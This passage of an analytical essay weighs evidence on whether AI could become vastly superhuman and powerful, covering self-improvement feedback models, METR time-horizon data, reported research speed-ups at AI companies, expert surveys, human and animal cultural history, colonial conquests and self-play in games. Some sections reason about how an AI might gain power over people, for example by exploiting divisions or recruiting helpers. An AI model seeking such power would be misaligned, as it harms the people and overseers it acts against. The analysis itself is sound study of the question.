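In the faster case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 5.3 years. Nothing physical grows to infinity, so the equation has to fail before then. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape well before that, but they do not know where it would bend.

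The slower case is less of a problem for Reach than it may seem, because growth slows but never stops. In Chalmers's example, each gain is half the previous one, so the total approaches a ceiling. A thousandfold improvement over 30 years could still take AI far past human level. The slower pace would also give people much more time to respond, which matters for the Gap premise.

### What could slow progress down

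Economists have good evidence that ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues showed that maintaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This effect would hold back self-improving AI, but progress would still accelerate after automation if λ/β were above 1. Taking λ as 1, Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated β at about 0.2 for chip density and about 3 for the productivity of the whole US economy. Progress would therefore accelerate if AI software resembles chips, but slow if it resembles the wider economy. In a 2025 analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden put λ/β for AI software between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle guess of 1.2. That range includes values on both sides of 1, so the question remains open.

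Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. Suppose that labour and experimental computing count equally, so that doubling both doubles research effort but doubling only one multiplies it by about 1.4. If better software adds AI researchers but no experiments, *R* rises only with the square root of *A*. Progress then speeds up only if half of λ exceeds β. In the favourable case above (λ at 1, β at 0.7), half of λ is only 0.5, so progress slows, and each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last.

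Better algorithms can also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If they do so as fast as they reduce the computation needed to run AI researchers, *R* is proportional to *A* again and the favourable case still holds. This requires small experiments to be informative. If researchers must test each idea on a model near the size of the largest ones, and the largest ones keep growing, the savings in computation allow few extra tests.

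Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether a shortage of chips would limit AI progress. In their basic model, labour and computing were substitutes, so plentiful AI researchers could make up for scarce chips. When they instead assumed that the size of useful experiments grows with the size of the leading models, labour and computing were complements, and a shortage of chips would eventually make extra researchers almost useless. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on an assumption that outsiders cannot easily check.

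A related problem is that some algorithms give large gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1 times in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and four times in a run of 10²⁵. Some apparent algorithmic progress would then come from larger training runs, and would disappear if the hardware stopped growing. Davidson accepts the point but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress over a few months, and training runs do not grow enough in that time to distort the measurement much. Davidson is guessing about what companies do in private, and asks them to publish the data.

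Data are a third possible constraint, since the supply of human writing is limited. Genewein and colleagues think AI companies may get past this "data wall" fairly smoothly by training on records of what AI systems do in simulations and in the real world. The new data help most where a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, such as by verifying a proof or testing a program. A computer cannot easily determine whether a research direction is promising. People can judge that to some extent, though they may become poor judges of work better than their own.

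The areas where AI has improved fastest provide some evidence of this problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. Progress did not speed up in the same way on another test, in which models had no external tools, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. Difficulty in grading would therefore be more likely to make capability uneven across fields than to halt progress generally. It would delay superhuman ability in strategy or management longer than in mathematics, so it bears at least as much on Breadth as on Reach. In some fields, real-world results can provide the grading, as when a drug trial shows whether patients recover, but those results are slow to arrive.

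The philosopher David Thorstad brings together several of these doubts in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad argues that the claim of sustained, accelerating growth is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, and that most of the evidence is against it. Ideas get harder to find, and a single necessary step that cannot go faster is enough to hold up the whole process. In several fields, including chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance.

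This is a good argument against confidence in an explosion. It is a weaker argument against Reach, because linear progress also passes human level if it continues for long enough, as it did in chess.

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, is also unworried by recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) says the "normal technology" view is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". But in the feedback model, growth speeds up smoothly even when λ exceeds β, so a discontinuity may be the wrong thing to wait for. Early on, the fast case is hard to distinguish from the slow one. In the worked example, the second doubling takes 9.7 months in the fast case and 14.8 in the slow one, a difference that ordinary variation between models could hide.

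### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements of AI progress come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

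OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon does not measure how long a model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new and harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in a little under two years.

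Measurements at this length are uncertain. METR (2026) expanded its task set to 228 in January, but only 31 of those tasks took people eight hours or more, and by May it was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The newer tasks are longer, but most of their human times are estimates, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Timing people properly is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

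Two outside checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single time horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the times humans took on the tasks, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. METR may also have used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could bias the trend, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

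Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time a task takes people is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this problem affects the recent part of the trend less than the early part.

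A more serious question is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear rules for success, and says that a model with an eight-hour horizon is closer to a new hire than to an employee who knows the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks from their own work. Faisal reports that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon in Naam's analysis was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times longer for the same models.

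Those minutes aren't comparable with METR's 27 hours, because they are for an 80% success rate rather than 50%, and a model only reaches 80% on much shorter tasks. The internal data may also include impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, ratios of 33 and 41 at the same success rate are too large to ignore. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, and this widening gap is harder to explain away than a constant one would be.

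METR has also started to test judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Every model was "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year earlier, but Faisal reports that METR now rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above" it. Other tests of research judgement, such as TasteVal and TASTE, have given mixed results.

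The time horizon also has a limitation that better tasks would not remove. It rates tasks by how long people take to complete them, so it cannot rate a task that no person can do. A model with a one-year horizon could do what a skilled person does in a year, probably faster. That would be strong evidence that AI had reached human level at such work, but only indirect evidence that it would exceed that level.

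### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If the feedback loop has begun, progress should be speeding up at the companies that use AI most. METR spent several months looking for such a speedup at Anthropic, with unusual access to internal information. It concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

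Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR also warns that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The main published measurement is an internal index of capabilities, so Lewis's doubt about equal units applies to "twice as fast".

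Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about a tenfold increase in researchers' output, with wide uncertainty. Progress in capability comes from better software and larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress, in turn, depends on researchers' output and experiments. If these count equally and experiments do not increase, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the required output keeps growing.

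Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's figure. This is weak confirmation, because Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments count equally, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people tried to make a training program run faster with the help of either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures only the gain from one model to a later one on one task, and the gain over working without AI could be larger.

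The Anthropic finding bears on some parts of the feedback loop more than others. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson considers the first stage much stronger than before, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour. The second stage has changed less. A twofold speed-up from labour rules out the view that scarce computing power would block any acceleration, but the scarcity could still limit acceleration later. Some of the recent progress may also have come from reinforcement learning, an unusually productive idea. That would strengthen the third stage, although there is no guarantee that another such idea will follow. Davidson therefore now expects full automation of AI research much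 sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

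At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in the company's latest advances (Financial Times, relayed in Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability Advancements*). A remark to a newspaper is weaker evidence than a measured index. Both statements could be true if the speed-up came after the October measurements, or if Kavukcuoglu meant to include milder forms of self-improvement, such as AI that prepares training data for its successors. Anthropic may also be further along.

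Neither company has handed its research over to AI. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, though it was a substantial advance on tasks with checkable answers. The fixed-hardware version of the feedback model assumes full automation, which has not happened yet.

### Surveys and forecasts

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers on almost exactly the question that Reach raises. It asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then asked how soon machines would be vastly better than people at all professions. In 2016 the median answer was a 10 per cent chance within two years and 50 per cent within thirty. In 2022 it was 10 per cent and 60 per cent. In both surveys the typical respondent thought a sudden jump unlikely, but by 2022 thought it more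 likely than not that AI would far exceed people within thirty years of reaching the supposed level.

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The survey's answers are now mainly of historical interest, and there were already reasons to be wary of them. The previous year's forecast had been 2060. When AI Impacts asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the respondents did not have a settled view.

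In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a newer panel of experts, whom it surveys repeatedly about AI. In the survey's rapid-progress scenario for 2030, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. On average, members expected about 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest to what had happened. The question concerns dates, so the answers don't show how soon members think vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI.

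Individual forecasters who have studied the recent data disagree more than these averages suggest. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of the speed-up at Anthropic leads to superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. Naam thinks such forecasts rely on test results that do not hold up in real work. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, the tasks that AI completes with 80 per cent success are more than a hundred times as long as those Naam finds inside OpenAI and Google.

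The extrapolation depends heavily on Cotra's condition. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI's contribution to research, the doubling at Anthropic would fade unless companies kept adding chips and people, and the move from human level to superintelligence could take decades.

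## What species and human history show about intelligence and power

The premise of Power holds that greater mental ability provides means of action that people lack. But if mental ability is not what makes people powerful, an AI could outperform the best people at every mental task and still be no more dangerous than they are. Nobody has yet built a generally superhuman machine to test this premise on, so much of the evidence comes from comparing people with other animals and with each other.

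### The species argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper on AI risk, summarizes the most common argument. People are physically weaker than many animals, but their mental abilities made them the dominant species, and the survival of gorillas and tigers now depends on what people choose to do. If a modest difference in brains gave people this control over chimpanzees, machines that exceeded people by a similar margin might gain the same control over people.

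Human and chimpanzee brains differ only modestly by some measures. The two lineages separated only five to six million years ago, according to Henrich and Tennie in *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has about three times as many neurons, roughly 86 billion against 28 billion. A factor of three is small in computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, which would triple it in less than six months, although nobody knows how to convert effective compute into an equivalent brain size.

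The argument works only if the difference in mental ability caused the difference in power, and if a further step up from human level would bring a similar gain. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees, for example, are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. The LessWrong essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees also live alongside leopards, which sometimes kill them. Grace adds that elephants do not rule gnats. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, though nearly all of them are in a part of the brain that mainly coordinates movement.

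Only one species out of millions has gained this kind of control through intelligence. The LessWrong essay suggests that people crossed a threshold that other animals did not, and leaves open whether there is another above people. A single case cannot settle this, because people differ from chimpanzees in language, hands, diet and group size as well as in brains, and nobody can rerun evolution with only one of these changed.

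Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, objects that people judge success by what intelligence is good at. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. This is a fair point about survival, but Power is about the ability to change the world as one chooses, and horseshoe crabs have very little of that. Klotz also argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it, which, if true, is evidence for Power.

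### Power grew while brains did not

Brains alone do not explain human power, or people would have had it from the beginning. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming is about 12,000 years old, so the species lived by hunting and gathering for 96 per cent of its history. Klotz puts the human population of 70,000 years ago at perhaps a few hundred thousand. There are now more than eight billion people, though their brains are no larger than their ancestors'.

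Early people had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, using tools of stone, bone and hide. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) compares two explanations for this spread. The first is that people are clever enough to work out how to live almost anywhere. The second, which the paper defends, is that nobody is clever enough to work this out for even one habitat. People survive by copying others, and small improvements add up over generations to tools and customs that no individual could have invented.

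Two European expeditions to the Canadian Arctic suggest how much survival can depend on skills learned from others. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, with a large library and enough food for three years. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island, and Franklin and all 128 of his officers and crew died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". But hunting seals for that fat took skill. In winter, a hunter had to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, probe its shape with a curved piece of antler, hang a bit of down over the opening and stand still in the dark until the down moved. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island in 1903 and 1904, he learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dog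 sleds, and his whole crew survived.

Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, so the difference seems to lie in what each group had learned. But other factors may have contributed. Boyd and colleagues mention that lead from the tinned food may have poisoned the sailors. The land was also poor and supported only small groups, and Franklin had 129 people to feed while Amundsen had seven. Some of Franklin's men might have starved even with the right skills.

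A better test is the history of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, because it follows one population over time. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable people. The survivors remembered that kayaks, fish spears and bows had existed, but could no longer make them. They went without these tools for about 40 years, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island and showed them how to make the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew again. They had lost much of their power over their surroundings and then regained it, without any change in their brains.

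Neanderthals also died out despite their large brains. Holmes (2016), in *The Secret of Our Success*, reports that their brains were probably slightly larger than those of modern people, but that they lived in small, scattered groups. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich suspects that too few of them shared ideas for their technology to improve much. This is a guess about a species that left few traces, and the climate or bad luck could also have contributed to their extinction.

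### What apes and children copy

Experiments with apes and children help show which mental abilities made this accumulation possible. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same large set of tests to children and apes. At two and a half, the children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about the physical world but much better on problems about other individuals, according to a summary in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*.

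Children are also much better than other great apes at copying. Henrich and Tennie describe a study in which two-year-old children and four other species of great ape watched one of their own kind solve a task in one of two ways. Only the children showed any sign of copying on their first attempt. When the researchers combined all the attempts, the other apes showed some sign of copying, but only in one of two sets of tasks.

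When an adult opens a puzzle box using some obviously unnecessary steps, children copy those steps too, while chimpanzees mostly skip them and get the reward more efficiently. The chimpanzees' behaviour looks more intelligent, but it would be a bad way to learn to cook bitter manioc, an Amazonian root that contains cyanide. Cooks there scrape, grate, soak and boil it, then leave it to stand for two days, and few of them know why. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that small amounts of cyanide have no taste but do serious harm over time. A clever cook who skipped the seemingly pointless steps could therefore poison the whole family without noticing.

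These results suggest that people differ from chimpanzees more in their talent for learning from others than in their talent for solving problems alone. But Herrmann and colleagues compared toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. Adult humans are far better than adult chimpanzees at physical problems too, and tests of toddlers can't show how much of that advantage comes from a larger brain maturing and how much from years of teaching.

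### A stone-age genius and a hundred thousand bomb-makers

Grace argues from the history of culture against the idea that an AI slightly more intelligent than people would quickly become much more powerful. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, a person of average intelligence in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has more power because of the intelligence of the many people who lived between them, and because trade, banks and the internet let him benefit from the work of strangers.

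Even within one society, intelligence seems to bring only moderate advantages. Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and observes that geniuses today live much like everyone else. She concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as anyone could buy more of the technology everyone already has, but would not get technology twice as good.

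Earnings are a poor measure of what ability adds, though. Someone who invents a vaccine may save millions of lives but earn a tiny fraction of what that is worth, and the inventor's society gains power even if the inventor does not. The potential for harm depends on whether a more capable mind can create new means of causing it, and salaries are little guide to that.

Grace's Manhattan Project example is a stronger argument because it is about new means. If a hundred thousand people took three years to make the atomic bomb, the project took 300,000 person-years of work, and an AI working alone at twice human speed would need 150,000 years.

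But many copies of an AI could work together. Ten thousand copies that each work ten times as fast as a person would supply as much labour as a hundred thousand people. Grace accepts that AI systems could together be more capable than a large number of people, and says that the total amount of AI labour is an empirical question that the usual argument for AI risk does not address. Her point is therefore a much stronger objection to expecting great power from a single superhuman mind than from a large population of them.

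Most of the project's workers built and ran the enormous plants that separated uranium and produced plutonium. Better ideas might have made the plants smaller, but the project would still have needed them. But no number of workers could have built the bomb before a few scientists discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Greater intelligence would probably have helped most with that kind of discovery, though an AI that made one would still need people or robots to build something with it.

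### Whether biology limits what people can do

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Grace and argue that human ability "is not constrained by biology". They point out that modern people have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate, and they call modern people already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. They attribute the difference to knowledge and tools, and count AI as one of those tools, so an advance in AI makes people more capable too. They think the effects of AI depend on power rather than intelligence, and that people can let AI become more capable without letting it become more powerful.

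Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution shaped people for life on the African savannah and did not select for the best possible performance at tasks such as forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this misses their point, which is that human performance depends on training, data and tools, all of which can keep improving.

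Narayanan and Kapoor are right that biology did not fix human ability at its stone-age level, but that doesn't mean biology imposes no limit. Carlsmith notes that human thinking, even in groups and with technology, still depends on brains with limited memory, speed and capacity to take in information. A better tool helps only if the person using it isn't the slowest part of the system. A biologist whose AI proposes a thousand experiments an hour can read only a few, and must either ignore the rest or let the AI choose. If the AI chooses better, the biologist adds nothing to the choice. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has happened in chess, where a human working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it, but they don't expect it in forecasting or persuasion.

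The distinction between capability and power is more useful. Grace points out that AI systems may have no property, vote or legal rights, and that people may treat them with suspicion. A capable system without the things that make people powerful could remain weak for a long time. This is a reason to doubt that an AI acting against everyone's wishes would quickly gain control. These disadvantages would limit an AI much less if its owner wanted it to cause harm, because the owner could supply the money, computers and legal identity it lacks.

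### Culture depends on minds

Intelligence is still important in the history of culture, because accumulating culture is something minds do. Henrich told Harvard Magazine (2023) that human cultural capacities are a specialised product of natural selection rather than a by-product of intelligence. Even so, these capacities are mental abilities, and chimpanzees have them to a much lesser degree.

The most direct way to separate the effects of brains from those of culture is to raise a chimpanzee as a human, and people have done this several times. Henrich and Tennie report that apes with extensive human training are generally better at social learning than other apes. But none has gained nearly as much as a human child does from the same upbringing. Only a few apes have been raised this way, and a human home may not suit them, but these cases are still good evidence that a rich culture gives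 little power to a mind that cannot absorb it.

Reasoning also matters for adding to accumulated culture. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple computer programs design virtual artefacts. Human reasoning was important for producing innovations, but groups made more complex artefacts than any individual could make alone in the same time. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* notes that culture starts to accumulate only when individuals are good enough at solving problems. Intelligence and culture therefore seem to multiply each other's effects rather than offer rival explanations of human power, since neither achieves much without the other.

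AI starts with an advantage that Alice the stone-age genius did not have, because much of the human stock is already in text. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 60 years would get through about 2.6 billion words. Developers train leading language models on more than ten trillion words, or nearly 4,000 such lifetimes of reading. Models learn less from each word than people do, but no person knows even a little about so many fields. Copies of a model can also share what they learn. Grace's own best guess is that AI systems will easily beat people at extracting information from the human stock and at coordinating with each other. If so, the rival explanation of human power is little reassurance, because AI may exceed people in the abilities that, on this explanation, made them successful.

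One reason for caution is that some knowledge is not in any text. The Polar Inuit could have described a kayak but still could not build one, and Grace notes that a factory contains its designers' work in a form that even its owner may not be able to explain. Another reason is that sharing everything may not be ideal. Derex and Boyd found that groups did best when they were large and only partially connected, possibly because people who all see the same designs stop trying different ones. Identical copies of an AI could have the same problem.

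Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, denies that AI could surpass people the way people surpassed chimpanzees. People went from having no symbolic language and no accumulating technology to having both, and Vinding thinks this step from zero to one can happen only once. On this view, future AI could improve on physics or biology but could not discover them for the first time, and people could still understand in general terms what it was doing.

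This is a good argument that AI would not be as incomprehensible to people as people are to chimpanzees. But people can understand an opponent and still be unable to resist it. A medieval general could have grasped the idea of a machine gun in a few minutes and would still have lost to an army that had one. Conflicts between human societies that all had language and accumulating technology help show how much a smaller gap can matter.

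### Small forces against large empires

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the best-known examples of small forces defeating much larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 600 men, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell. It had perhaps 200,000 people, more than almost any city in Europe. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, although an army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. The Spanish had steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, but they were not more intelligent than the people they conquered. The conquests are therefore evidence about whether better weapons and transport let a few people defeat many, not about what greater intelligence does.

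Spanish success in Mexico and Peru owed much to disease and its effects, which the conquerors had not planned. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed the new emperor before the Spanish came back. In Peru, an epidemic that may have come from Europeans had probably killed Atahualpa's father, and Atahualpa had only just won the civil war that followed.

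The Spanish conquerors also had much local help. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' enemies, above all from the city-state of Tlaxcala, made up most of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521, and Pizarro found allies among peoples who resented Inca rule. Six hundred Europeans joined, and eventually dominated, one side of an existing conflict rather than defeating an empire on their own. An AI might also use such divisions, but it would first have to persuade or pay large numbers of people to work for it.

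The Portuguese conquest of Malacca, a rich trading port in Southeast Asia, is a partial test of whether European conquests depended on disease, because Malacca's people had long been exposed to the same illnesses as Europeans. In 1511 Afonso de Albuquerque took the city with about 1,200 men, although it had many more defenders and guns of its own. So a lead in ships and weapons could beat larger numbers without help from an epidemic. Portugal held the port for 130 years, but that lead never won it control of much of the surrounding country.

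Histories of conquest also give more attention to the expeditions that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with much the same technology as Cortés and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Looking only at Cortés and Pizarro would lead us to greatly overestimate how often a small force with better weapons wins.

The Spanish had a large technological lead over the Aztecs and Incas. People in Europe and Asia had been smelting iron for some 3,000 years, while the Aztecs and Incas did not smelt it. Machines that were slightly better than people at research would take a long time to build a comparable lead, unless they also worked much faster or in much larger numbers. If AI only had the same access to existing technology as people, it would have no such lead.

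Even a large lead mattered less when the other side had time to adapt. The Mapuche of southern Chile lost battles to Spanish cavalry in the 1540s and 1550s, then got horses, learned to fight on them and changed their tactics. They drove the Spanish out of most of their territory around 1600 and kept their independence until the 1880s.

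## What games and training experiments show about passing human teachers

Experiments can show whether a machine that learns from people could become better than its teachers. The history of conquest cannot, because it concerns people with better tools. The question matters for Reach and Breadth because language models start by learning to predict human writing, and a perfect imitator would make people's mistakes as often as people do. If AI could not get past this "imitation ceiling", it might become faster and cheaper than people but never more able.

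### Averaging out human mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that the ceiling is real in a simple case. Suppose that *k* experts answer the same questions equally often, and that a model learns to give each answer as frequently as they do. Its average score is then

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

where *R* is the average score, the *f*ᵢ are the experts and *f̄* is the model. An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so the model cannot beat the best expert.

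A model trained to imitate people can pick their most common choice instead of copying how often they make each one. Suppose that 40 per cent of chess players find the best move in some position, while the rest divide evenly among six bad ones. A perfect imitator plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, but a model that always picks the most common move plays it every time. Engineers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, which is like taking a vote among the players. The method fails if most players make the same mistake, because the model then always makes it too.

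To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on records of online chess games, limiting each model to players below a certain rating. The models saw only the moves and results, not the rules. At a temperature near zero, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,450. With that 450-point lead, it should score about 93 per cent against the best players it had learned from. The model limited to 1,300 reached about 1,500. Most of the gain came from a few positions.

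A third model learned from players rated up to 1,500 and did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer independent errors to cancel out. They also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

People often share misconceptions, and a vote does not correct these. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two other ways for a model to surpass its sources. One is to learn from whoever knows the subject. Lawyers write more about law than other people do, so correct statements about law may be common in the training data even if most people are wrong about it. In an experiment with made-up facts, simulated experts who each knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts could together train an accurate model, if there were enough of them and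 they mostly wrote about what they knew. The other way is to combine knowledge. If one expert knows which town someone was born in and another knows which country the town is in, a model may be able to name the person's country of birth when neither expert could.

A well-run organisation can also take votes, consult specialists and pool what they know, so these methods mainly help AI to surpass individuals. Combining knowledge is a partial exception. One model can learn from ten thousand specialists, but those specialists form about 50 million pairs, too many for every pair to meet.

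Human ability also limits models trained to imitate text less than models trained to imitate chess moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that text includes the results sections of scientific papers. To predict a result from the text before it, a model would need information that the scientists did not have when they began the experiment.

### Search and self-play

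Search can find moves that people don't already play, which a vote among human moves cannot do. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, starting from the rules and random moves.

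AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that suggests promising moves in a position and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses these suggestions to search through possible continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network so that its first guess is closer to the move the search found and its estimate is closer to the game's actual result. The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

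Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, measured how much the search adds. The full program had a rating of 5,185, and the network without search had 3,055. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version later won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

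The same paper includes a direct test of whether imitating people limits how well a program can play. Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture to copy expert human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training.

AlphaZero also applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It had overtaken Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

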